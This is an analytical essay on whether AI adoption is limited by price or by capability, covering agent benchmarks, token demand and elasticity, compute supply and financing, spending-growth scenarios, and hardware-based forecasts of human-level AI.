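With checking included, making the AI ten times cheaper extends the longest worthwhile task by only 10–20%, because most of the cost is now human time. Doubling the model's horizon doubles the length of that task. So once agents are this cheap, better ability saves much more than cheaper computing does. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent. If a model fails because it doesn't understand the task, it may fail on every retry.

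High reliability is even harder to buy. If the chance of failure stays constant during a task, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person under two minutes. If the chance of failure falls as the task goes on, the limit drops to about six seconds, because more of the failures come early. A company that can't tolerate mistakes therefore has little use for an agent with a long 50% horizon, however cheap it is.

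### Tests of finished work

METR's tasks test whether an agent can solve a well-defined problem. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects in areas such as product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

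Price was clearly not the obstacle then, because even a free agent would have been useless on 97.5% of the projects. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the best score was still below 5% around mid-2026. By November it had risen sharply:

| Model | Projects completed to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
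| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, and Anthropic charges 20% less per token for it. The lower price can't explain the gain, since the index measures quality. Fable 5.2 also ran below its highest effort setting, so the gain did not come simply from letting it think for as long as possible.

Better ability also lowers the cost of each accepted project. Suppose one attempt uses a million new input tokens, a million output tokens and 100 million tokens reread from the cache, which costs $68 at Fable 5.2's prices. If 41.3% of attempts succeed, each accepted project costs about $165. At the same token prices, it would cost $2,720 with the 2.5% success rate of a year earlier. A client would also have to check 40 pieces of work on average to find a good one at the lower rate, compared with two or three at the higher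 rate.

These are averages over many projects, so a client could not pay $165 for any given project and expect it to be done. Models probably fail on some kinds of project almost every time. For the 58.7% of projects that Fable 5.2 did not complete, the client needs a better model or a person.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI to do several of his tasks. It failed at all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the same standards they would apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

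The models tested in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also fell short of the employee standard, even though they included the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

A score of 65% means the work met about two-thirds of the criteria, not that two-thirds of the tasks were finished. An article with good analysis and a wrong number in its main chart might score well, but Epoch AI couldn't publish it. Finding the error would take someone who knows the subject almost as well as the author.

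AI work that falls short of the required standard can still save money. If a task takes an employee eight hours, and checking and repairing an AI draft takes four, the AI has halved the labour cost. If finding and fixing the faults takes nine hours, using the draft costs more than doing the task without it, even if the draft was free. In both cases, the employee's time matters far more than the cost of running the AI.

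Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of freelance projects but did not meet the standard for an employee, probably partly because employees' work depends more on context. A freelance client has to write a brief that a stranger can follow, while an employee's tasks often depend on earlier projects, house style and knowledge of what co-workers want. Hong and colleagues designed their tests so that models had to gather this context themselves. Replacing an employee also takes consistent performance across many kinds of task, whereas a freelancer can specialise.

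### What buyers do when prices fall

How buyers respond to lower prices is a more direct test of whether cost holds back the use of AI. From October to November 2026, paid use of large models rose 79% in tokens, the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Economists summarise such a response as an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. For large changes it is best to use logarithms:

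elasticity = ln(1.79) ÷ ln(0.61) = 0.58 ÷ (−0.49) ≈ −1.2

If lower prices caused the whole increase, halving the price would multiply use by 2.3 and raise spending by about 15%. Cost would then be holding back a good deal of use. But several other factors could have produced the same figures.

AI use was already growing quickly, and spending had risen 40% the month before. If token use would have grown 20% in November at unchanged prices, only the rest of the increase was a response to price, and the elasticity is about −0.8. If it would have grown 40%, the elasticity is about −0.5. If underlying growth was above 9% a month, the elasticity is between zero and −1, which means total spending was lower than it would have been without the price cuts.

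The average price can also fall without any seller cutting prices. It is weighted by tokens, so it drops when cheap models gain customers, and EconoTimes reported higher use of two such models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. If all the October customers had carried on as before, and the extra 79% of tokens had come from models costing a tenth of the old average, spending would have risen 8% and the average price would have fallen 40%, which is almost exactly what happened. No price changes in this example, so the calculated elasticity would not measure how buyers respond to price.

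The report covers a single month and doesn't name the source of its data. It also counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model, though the two may do very different amounts of work. Most importantly, it doesn't show whether customers used the extra tokens for new tasks, which would suggest that cost had been the limit, or for more of the same work.

Evidence from individual companies suggests that cost is not what limits their use of AI, at least for those that use it most. Phillips reports that AI spending slowed sharply in 2026 even as use surged. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most, and that a fairly cheap model could do a lot of the work. If lower prices made many more tasks profitable for these companies, we would expect them to spend more of their savings on tokens.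 However, they may simply need time to find new uses, and the reported change is a slowdown in spending, not a fall.

Price still affects which model is used for a task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark, GDPx, around fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks are therefore a poor guide to the average job. The alternative to Fable 5.2 is usually a cheaper model, so its price does not necessarily mean that people keep doing the work.

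A customer may still hire a person if the cheap model isn't good enough and the best one costs too much. Cost and ability are then both limits, and either improving the cheap model or lowering the price of the best one would solve the problem. This situation is more likely with difficult work that pays little, because the best models cost more than good ones.

### Organisations as the limit

Companies might be slow to use AI even if it were cheap and able to do the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

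A software example illustrates their argument. Suppose a change takes ten days from request to release, and programmers spend four of them writing code. The other six go on agreeing what to build, reviewing the code, testing it with customers and getting approval. An agent that writes the code instantly and for free cuts the total to six days, so the company releases changes 1.7 times as fast. To gain more, it must change the other steps, for instance by letting agents review one another's work. Managers must then decide which mistakes they can accept and who is responsible for them.

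Cheaper computing does not shorten those six days. More capable models might, if managers came to trust an agent's work enough to check less of it. The organisational limit is partly a delayed effect of the limit on ability, since people need experience with a reliable system before they will rely on it. It also has other causes, such as legal liability, contracts and staff who would lose their jobs.

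Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The results above fit this. Redwood Research estimates that AI can do software tasks that would take people months or years if it can test its own work, while no model has yet met Epoch AI's standard on tasks that include planning a research project. Much of the cost of using AI on open-ended work is the time people spend explaining what they want and judging the results, and cheaper chips don't lower that cost.

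## How long can spending outpace hardware?

Since 2012, developers have increased AI compute mostly by spending more. They can't keep raising spending several-fold a year for much longer unless AI transforms the economy. At recent growth rates, investment in AI chips and data centres would reach a tenth of world output by about 2031. When spending growth slows, progress will depend more on better chips and algorithms, but algorithms may then improve more slowly too.

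### More chips, running for longer

By Brown and Fogelson's figures, better hardware supplied about a quarter of the doublings in training compute since 2012. Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method, studying models that were among the ten largest training runs when they came out. It found that since 2018 the speed of each chip had grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Faster chips therefore account for 27% of the doublings, and using more chips for longer accounts for the rest.

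Costs give a more direct measure, because faster chips usually have higher prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value that chips lose during a training run and adds the cost of electricity. On this measure, the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2018, so higher spending accounted for roughly 60% of the doublings in compute. The remaining 40% is more than chip prices alone would suggest, probably because developers were switching to shorter number formats and tensor cores at the time.

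### Spending in 2026

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it now doubles every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and sales may have dipped only because Nvidia was between two generations of chips.

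Spending accounts for more than half of this growth as well. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If each dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computation as it did the year before, capacity should grow 2.2- to 2.6-fold a year, which matches the sales data.

Anthropic and OpenAI can increase their compute faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, they used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation. Much of the rest went to running other companies' models or selecting the posts and advertisements people see on social media. If the two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

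After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing fourfold a year while chips improve 1.5-fold a year, investors would have to spend 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Growing 2.7-fold a year, it would pass $7 trillion two years later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

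### How much AI can the world's chips run?

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimates how many tokens per second the newest Nvidia chips could produce. It covers 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in racks of 72 chips. A typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

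The first step is to work out how long one rack of GB200s takes to serve a batch of B users, in milliseconds:

| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time to move data | What limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | B | 0.9 + 0.0005B | Arithmetic |
| Writing the answers | 0.3B | 868 + 0.5B | Memory bandwidth |

The chips load the model's parameters once to process a whole batch of prompts, but load them again for each token of the answers. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which a rack can load in 0.87 milliseconds, and loading them 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds.

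Loading the model takes the same 868 milliseconds however many users are in the batch. That is 87 milliseconds per user with ten users, and one millisecond per user with 868. Users can't share the other part of the reading time, 0.5B, because each conversation has its own key-value cache.

While data moves from memory, the chips' arithmetic circuits can start on the next batch of prompts. With B users, the whole job then takes as long as the larger of the two totals, about 1.3B for arithmetic or 869 + 0.5B for moving data. On these rounded figures, a rack's output stops rising at about 1,100 users. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives about 870 users, or 130 if each prompt has 25,000 tokens.

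Epoch AI also assumed that providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them at once. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, so a rack could in theory produce over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI reduced this to 400,000 after comparing its calculations with 111 tests on real machines. The world's GB200s would fill about 26,000 racks, enough to produce more than 10 billion tokens a second, and adding the GB300s brings the total to about 20 billion. If each prompt has 128,000 tokens, as in long coding sessions, the same chips could produce only about 500 million tokens a second.

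The high figure is uncertain because few of the tests used close to a full rack. Epoch AI's uncorrected model overestimated speeds in the tests fivefold on average, but the correction for a full rack was only 1.6-fold. The estimate also assumes that all of these chips are available to serve users, which raises it. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so about 40% of its compute spending went on serving users. Leaving out all older and non-Nvidia chips lowers the estimate.

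### Is demand growing faster than supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure. Google reported that it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year.

These totals include input, which takes much less computing to process than output. If one token in nine is output, as in the typical request above, providers were producing about 570 million output tokens a second. The chips could produce 35 times that number for short requests. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, that surplus would last a little over three years.

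For long requests there may be no surplus. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens would be used if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. For 14 million engineers, these rates come to between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

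This is weak evidence about demand. Apple's $300 is a spending limit, and engineers at other companies may have less use for AI or smaller budgets. The tenfold growth is in tokens served, at prices that changed during the year. Unless many chips had been idle, providers could not have served ten times as many tokens from models of the same size with 3.4 times the capacity, so part of the growth must have come from smaller or more efficient models. Demand for large models probably grew less than tenfold.

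Events since May suggest a shortage, mainly of the best models. Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose, as expected if Epoch AI's argument is right, but capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than Epoch AI had estimated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned to grow about tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report that Parekh quotes in *AI*. A company that misjudges demand by that much can't get enough chips at short notice.

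Users notice the shortage mostly as usage limits. The analyst Nick Patience reports that in a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said these limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. OpenAI removed a five-hour usage cap for some ChatGPT subscribers during the summer and restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026).

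Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, so a provider that charges a flat monthly fee has to limit use at some point. A usage limit alone therefore doesn't prove that chips are scarce. The difference between Claude's and Gemini's limits is better evidence of scarcity, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, while Anthropic rents most of its chips and has grown faster than it planned.

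### Revenue

AI companies can keep raising their spending as long as revenue keeps up or investors expect it to. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. You and Bye call that extrapolation very naive, but it shows that either growth slows within about six years or AI changes the whole economy.

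Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on compute. In 2025, it spent $6.8 billion on compute and had $4.5 billion in revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute, while its revenue had reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July. Compute spending thus fell from about 150% of revenue to about 60%. The 60% figure is slightly too low, because the revenue includes the cut that cloud platforms take from sales made through them. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which was still more than its annual revenue rate of just over $40 billion in August.

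Revenue growth may already be slowing. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, wrote in October that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, but more slowly than before.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on compute, 14 times its annualized revenue in July, according to the filing for its November share sale. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, but Anthropic would spend about $120 billion in that time if its spending kept growing fourfold a year. It must therefore sign more contracts soon, or its compute will grow more slowly.

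### Borrowing

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips while it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind this expansion. Investors such as private credit funds lent most of the money, and larger companies guaranteed much of the debt.

In the biggest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. Lenders wanted 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because they are last in line to be repaid. Google gives similar support to the data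 centres, which account for another $15.2 billion.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading companies. The deal supports this, since investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom. But Broadcom and Google both profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so their guarantees are not independent evidence that the expansion will be profitable. If demand for AI fell, both companies could face large claims on those guarantees while their own sales were falling.

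Smaller companies already have trouble borrowing. In November, Patience reported that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded about 15%. Another supplier, Lambda, had missed a deadline, and Anthropic could end its $34.9 billion contract with the company. Up to $44.6 billion of compute from Nscale depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found.

High interest rates alone would do little to slow the growth of compute. Raising the rate on a five-year loan from 5.75% to 15% increases each payment by about a quarter, if the loan is repaid in equal yearly instalments. That offsets roughly seven months of chip improvement at 49% a year. The greater danger is that lenders may refuse to lend at any rate if revenue disappoints.

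### Chips and memory

Money can't buy chips that manufacturers have no capacity to make. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates how long developers must wait as their plans grow:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
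| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Epoch AI argued that these longer waits would slow growth, because investors would want to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next. It estimated that a developer on course to own $1 trillion of compute in about 2030 would be delayed until about 2035.

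So far, investors have been less patient than this argument assumes. They lent to Anthropic before its revenue surged, and OpenAI's spending on compute tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. But the physical delays remain, and Anthropic's commitments alone are now large enough to require new factories. Makers of high-bandwidth memory also need years to build a factory.

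Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes runs much longer than a year as unlikely. If runs had stayed the same length since 2018, training compute would have grown about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Developers could make up the difference only by using even more chips at once.

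### Three scenarios

Brown and Fogelson's essay for MIT FutureTech describes three possible outcomes. In the first, AI that transforms the economy needs only a few more tenfold increases in spending, and developers build it before investors lose patience. In the second, building it takes longer, but better models earn enough to pay for steady growth in compute. In the third, the next breakthrough needs far more compute than anyone can pay for, larger models don't earn back their cost, and developers have to wait decades for better hardware.

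All three depend on the claim that spending can't keep growing at its current rate. MIT FutureTech projects that if it did, the cost of training a leading model would exceed world GDP by 2040. This projection can't be based on the essay's growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, because that rate is for compute, not dollars. If costs grew at that rate from the essay's estimate of $105 million for a model like Claude Opus, they would exceed world GDP in 2036.

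Cottier and colleagues measured spending directly. They estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million. If spending grew 2.4-fold a year from there, it would pass today's world output of about $130 trillion in 2040, or between 2037 and 2045 given their interval for the growth rate. This supports MIT FutureTech's date, though the trend behind that date ends in 2023.

Other kinds of spending would hit the limit sooner. Anthropic's total spending on compute would pass world output in about 2032 if it kept growing fourfold a year. All investment in AI chips and data centres, growing 70% a year from $1 trillion, would reach a tenth of world output in about 2031. About a quarter of world output goes into investment of any kind, so AI would then take about 40% of all investment. Spending growth will have to slow well before 2040 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

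In 2026, revenue is growing quickly enough to pay for more compute, which is evidence against the third scenario for now. This evidence doesn't help distinguish the first two, which would look the same until transformative AI either arrived or failed to arrive. The third scenario would become more likely if revenue grew much more slowly than compute spending for a year or more.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes something close to the third scenario. It argues that funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. Waiting for hardware alone would be slow, since computation per dollar takes 17 years to improve a thousandfold at 49% a year, and 26 years at 30%. Better algorithms would shorten the wait.

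### What happens if spending slows

Effective compute is the product of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so it grows more slowly when spending growth slows. Suppose computation per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models. If spending triples every year, effective compute grows 3 × 1.4 × 2.8 ≈ 11.8-fold a year. If spending grows 1.3-fold, like the revenue of a mature technology company, effective compute grows 5.1-fold. If spending is flat, effective compute still grows 3.9-fold, and a thousandfold increase takes about five years, compared with about three when spending triples every year.

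This is probably too optimistic, because algorithms may not keep improving at the same rate. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and some improvements help only in larger training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the compute available for experiments sets the pace of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

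Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, with both rates measured in logarithms. If the growth rate of experiment compute halves, so does the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

The last two columns of the table apply this rule to the example, on the assumption that compute for experiments grows as fast as all other compute:

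| Yearly growth in spending | Effective compute, algorithms at 2.8-fold | Years to 1,000-fold | Effective compute, algorithms slow too | Years to 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.8-fold | 2.8 | 11.8-fold | 2.8 |
| 1.3-fold | 5.1-fold | 4.2 | 2.8-fold | 6.7 |
| None | 3.9-fold | 5.1 | 1.8-fold | 12 |

If algorithms depend entirely on compute, a thousandfold gain takes about four times as long when spending is flat as when it triples every year.

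Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 50% time horizons, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. They used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they forecast a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years.

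The model was tested by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family the algorithms are the same, so any difference should come from compute. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, and ten times as much compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the test covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly among the largest models. If they really do level off, the delays would be longer.

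Their forecast also assumes that AI systems doing research cannot speed up progress without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent such a speed-up. When Whitfill and colleagues included the contribution of human researchers in their model, halving compute growth still slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. They did not test the effect of a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers.

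A company that owns its chips would feel a slowdown in spending growth gradually, because it keeps its old chips when it buys more. Suppose it has tripled its spending on chips every year and then holds spending flat, while chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year. If it retires no chips, its total computing capacity still doubles in the first year, then grows 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

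## Can hardware prices tell us when human-level AI becomes practical?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict the date of human-level AI from the price of computing. They estimate how much computation the human brain does, then work out when that much computation will cost no more than a person's labour. The method has predicted hardware prices fairly well. But on a middling estimate of the brain's computation, the hardware became affordable about a decade ago, and AI still can't do most people's jobs. Hardware prices are more useful for the narrower question of how long after the first human-level AI we would wait for one that costs less than a worker.

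### Moravec's retina

The best-known early estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain comes from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), which compares the human retina with robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

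In *When will computer hardware*, a journal article from the same year, Moravec added a check from chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient when applied to chess. This check is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency, and 1/3 or 1/300 might have seemed just as plausible.

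Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed rose a hundredfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10^12 a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. Scaling by volume instead gave 10^14, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2030.

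That hardware forecast has held up well. An H100 cost about $26,000 in late 2025 and does 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations a second, so $1,000 buys about 4 × 10^13 operations a second. This is close to Moravec's figure for the brain, although his figure is in instructions, which are not quite the same as floating-point operations, and the H100's price doesn't include the server it needs.

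Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought hardware was the wrong thing to forecast because the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and the field was missing theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that hardware was far too slow even for basic vision, and wrote in 1998 that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable". By then, a few supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, but he saw no reason for anyone to tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person.

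### Three dollars an hour

By 2015, enough computing power to match a human brain, by Moravec's estimate, cost about $3 an hour. Grace (2015) calculated this in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The paper converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and found that each FLOP/s cost about 10^−13 dollars an hour. On these figures, the hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009.

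Grace pointed out that if Moravec's estimate were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of the two assumptions was wrong. Other estimates of the brain's computation gave very different prices:

| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 |
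| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons that send simple pulses | 10^18 | $100,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity in detail | 10^22 | $1 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, the chemistry of cells as well | 10^25 | $1 trillion |

If computation per dollar improves by 49% a year, each tenfold change in the estimate moves the date by almost six years. The dates implied by the first and third rows are therefore about 26 years apart.

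Forecasters also disagreed about the price at which a machine becomes worth buying. Moravec's threshold was a computer that matched the brain and cost $1,000. Grace calculated that such a machine, used 40 hours a week for three years, would cost 16 cents an hour, far less than its work would be worth. A computer that did $50-an-hour work for three years would be worth about $1 million, so Grace expected someone to build it at that price. Using $1 million instead of $1,000 makes the predicted date more than a decade earlier, and Grace's threshold seems more sensible.

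The price also depends on which property of the brain one tries to match. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a lowest estimate of $2 an hour for matching the brain's arithmetic. Matching its internal communication, measured by how fast a computer can follow links in a large network, would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

### A 30% chance that it has already happened

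AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) turned these prices into a forecast. "Human-level hardware" there means hardware that does as many computations per second as a brain at a similar cost to a person. The time until it arrives is:

T = ln(H ÷ C) ÷ ln(R)

H is the computation per dollar that would match a person, C is the computation per dollar available now, and R is the yearly improvement. Paying someone $100 an hour nonstop for three years costs $2.6 million. AI Impacts estimated from communication speeds that the brain performs between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing this range by $2.6 million gives an H of 4 × 10^9 to 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar.

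With equally wide ranges for C and R, the estimated date ranged from 2003 to 2058. AI Impacts then gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later, but said it was not confident in these numbers.

We can now check the forecast against real chips. At $26,000, an H100 provides 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, near the middle of the range for H on a logarithmic scale. Including the cost of the rest of the data centre lowers this figure. Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. By AI Impacts' definition, human-level hardware is therefore arriving about now, give or take a decade.

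### How much computation is enough?

The most thorough estimate of the brain's computation is Carlsmith's (2020) *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for Open Philanthropy after talks with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. This may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would do.

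The main method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which neurons signal to one another, and each probably carries a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith compared this with three other methods:

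| Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up from image classifiers that do part of the visual cortex's work | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply the Landauer limit to the brain's 20 watts | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Compare the brain's communication with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

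Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The physical limit in the table is not strict, because the brain may not work by anything like standard arithmetic. The other methods also involve a good deal of guesswork. For example, the one based on image classifiers requires guessing what share of the visual cortex is devoted to recognising objects.

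### What a brain's worth of computing costs in 2026

One H100 does almost exactly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at October 2026 rents Carlsmith's central estimate costs $2.74 an hour. If the chip reaches only 40% of its rated speed, the price is about $7, and with 8-bit numbers at full speed it is about $1.40. All of these are far below the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, and the power includes cooling and other overhead:

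| FLOP/s | H100s | Rent per hour | Power | Compared with a brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 | 18 watts | 0.9 times |
| 10^15 | 1 | $2.74 | 1.75 kilowatts | 88 times |
| 10^17 | 100 | $274 | 175 kilowatts | 8,800 times |
| 10^21 | 1 million | $2.7 million | 1.75 gigawatts | 88 million times |

On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, the brain is much more energy-efficient than an H100, which alone draws 700 watts, 35 times as much as the brain. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, they will close that gap in about 2033, eleven years after the H100's release. Ordinary CMOS chips could improve that much, since Ho and colleagues' typical limit for them is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. But if the brain's work takes 10^17 FLOP/s, CMOS chips would probably never match its efficiency.

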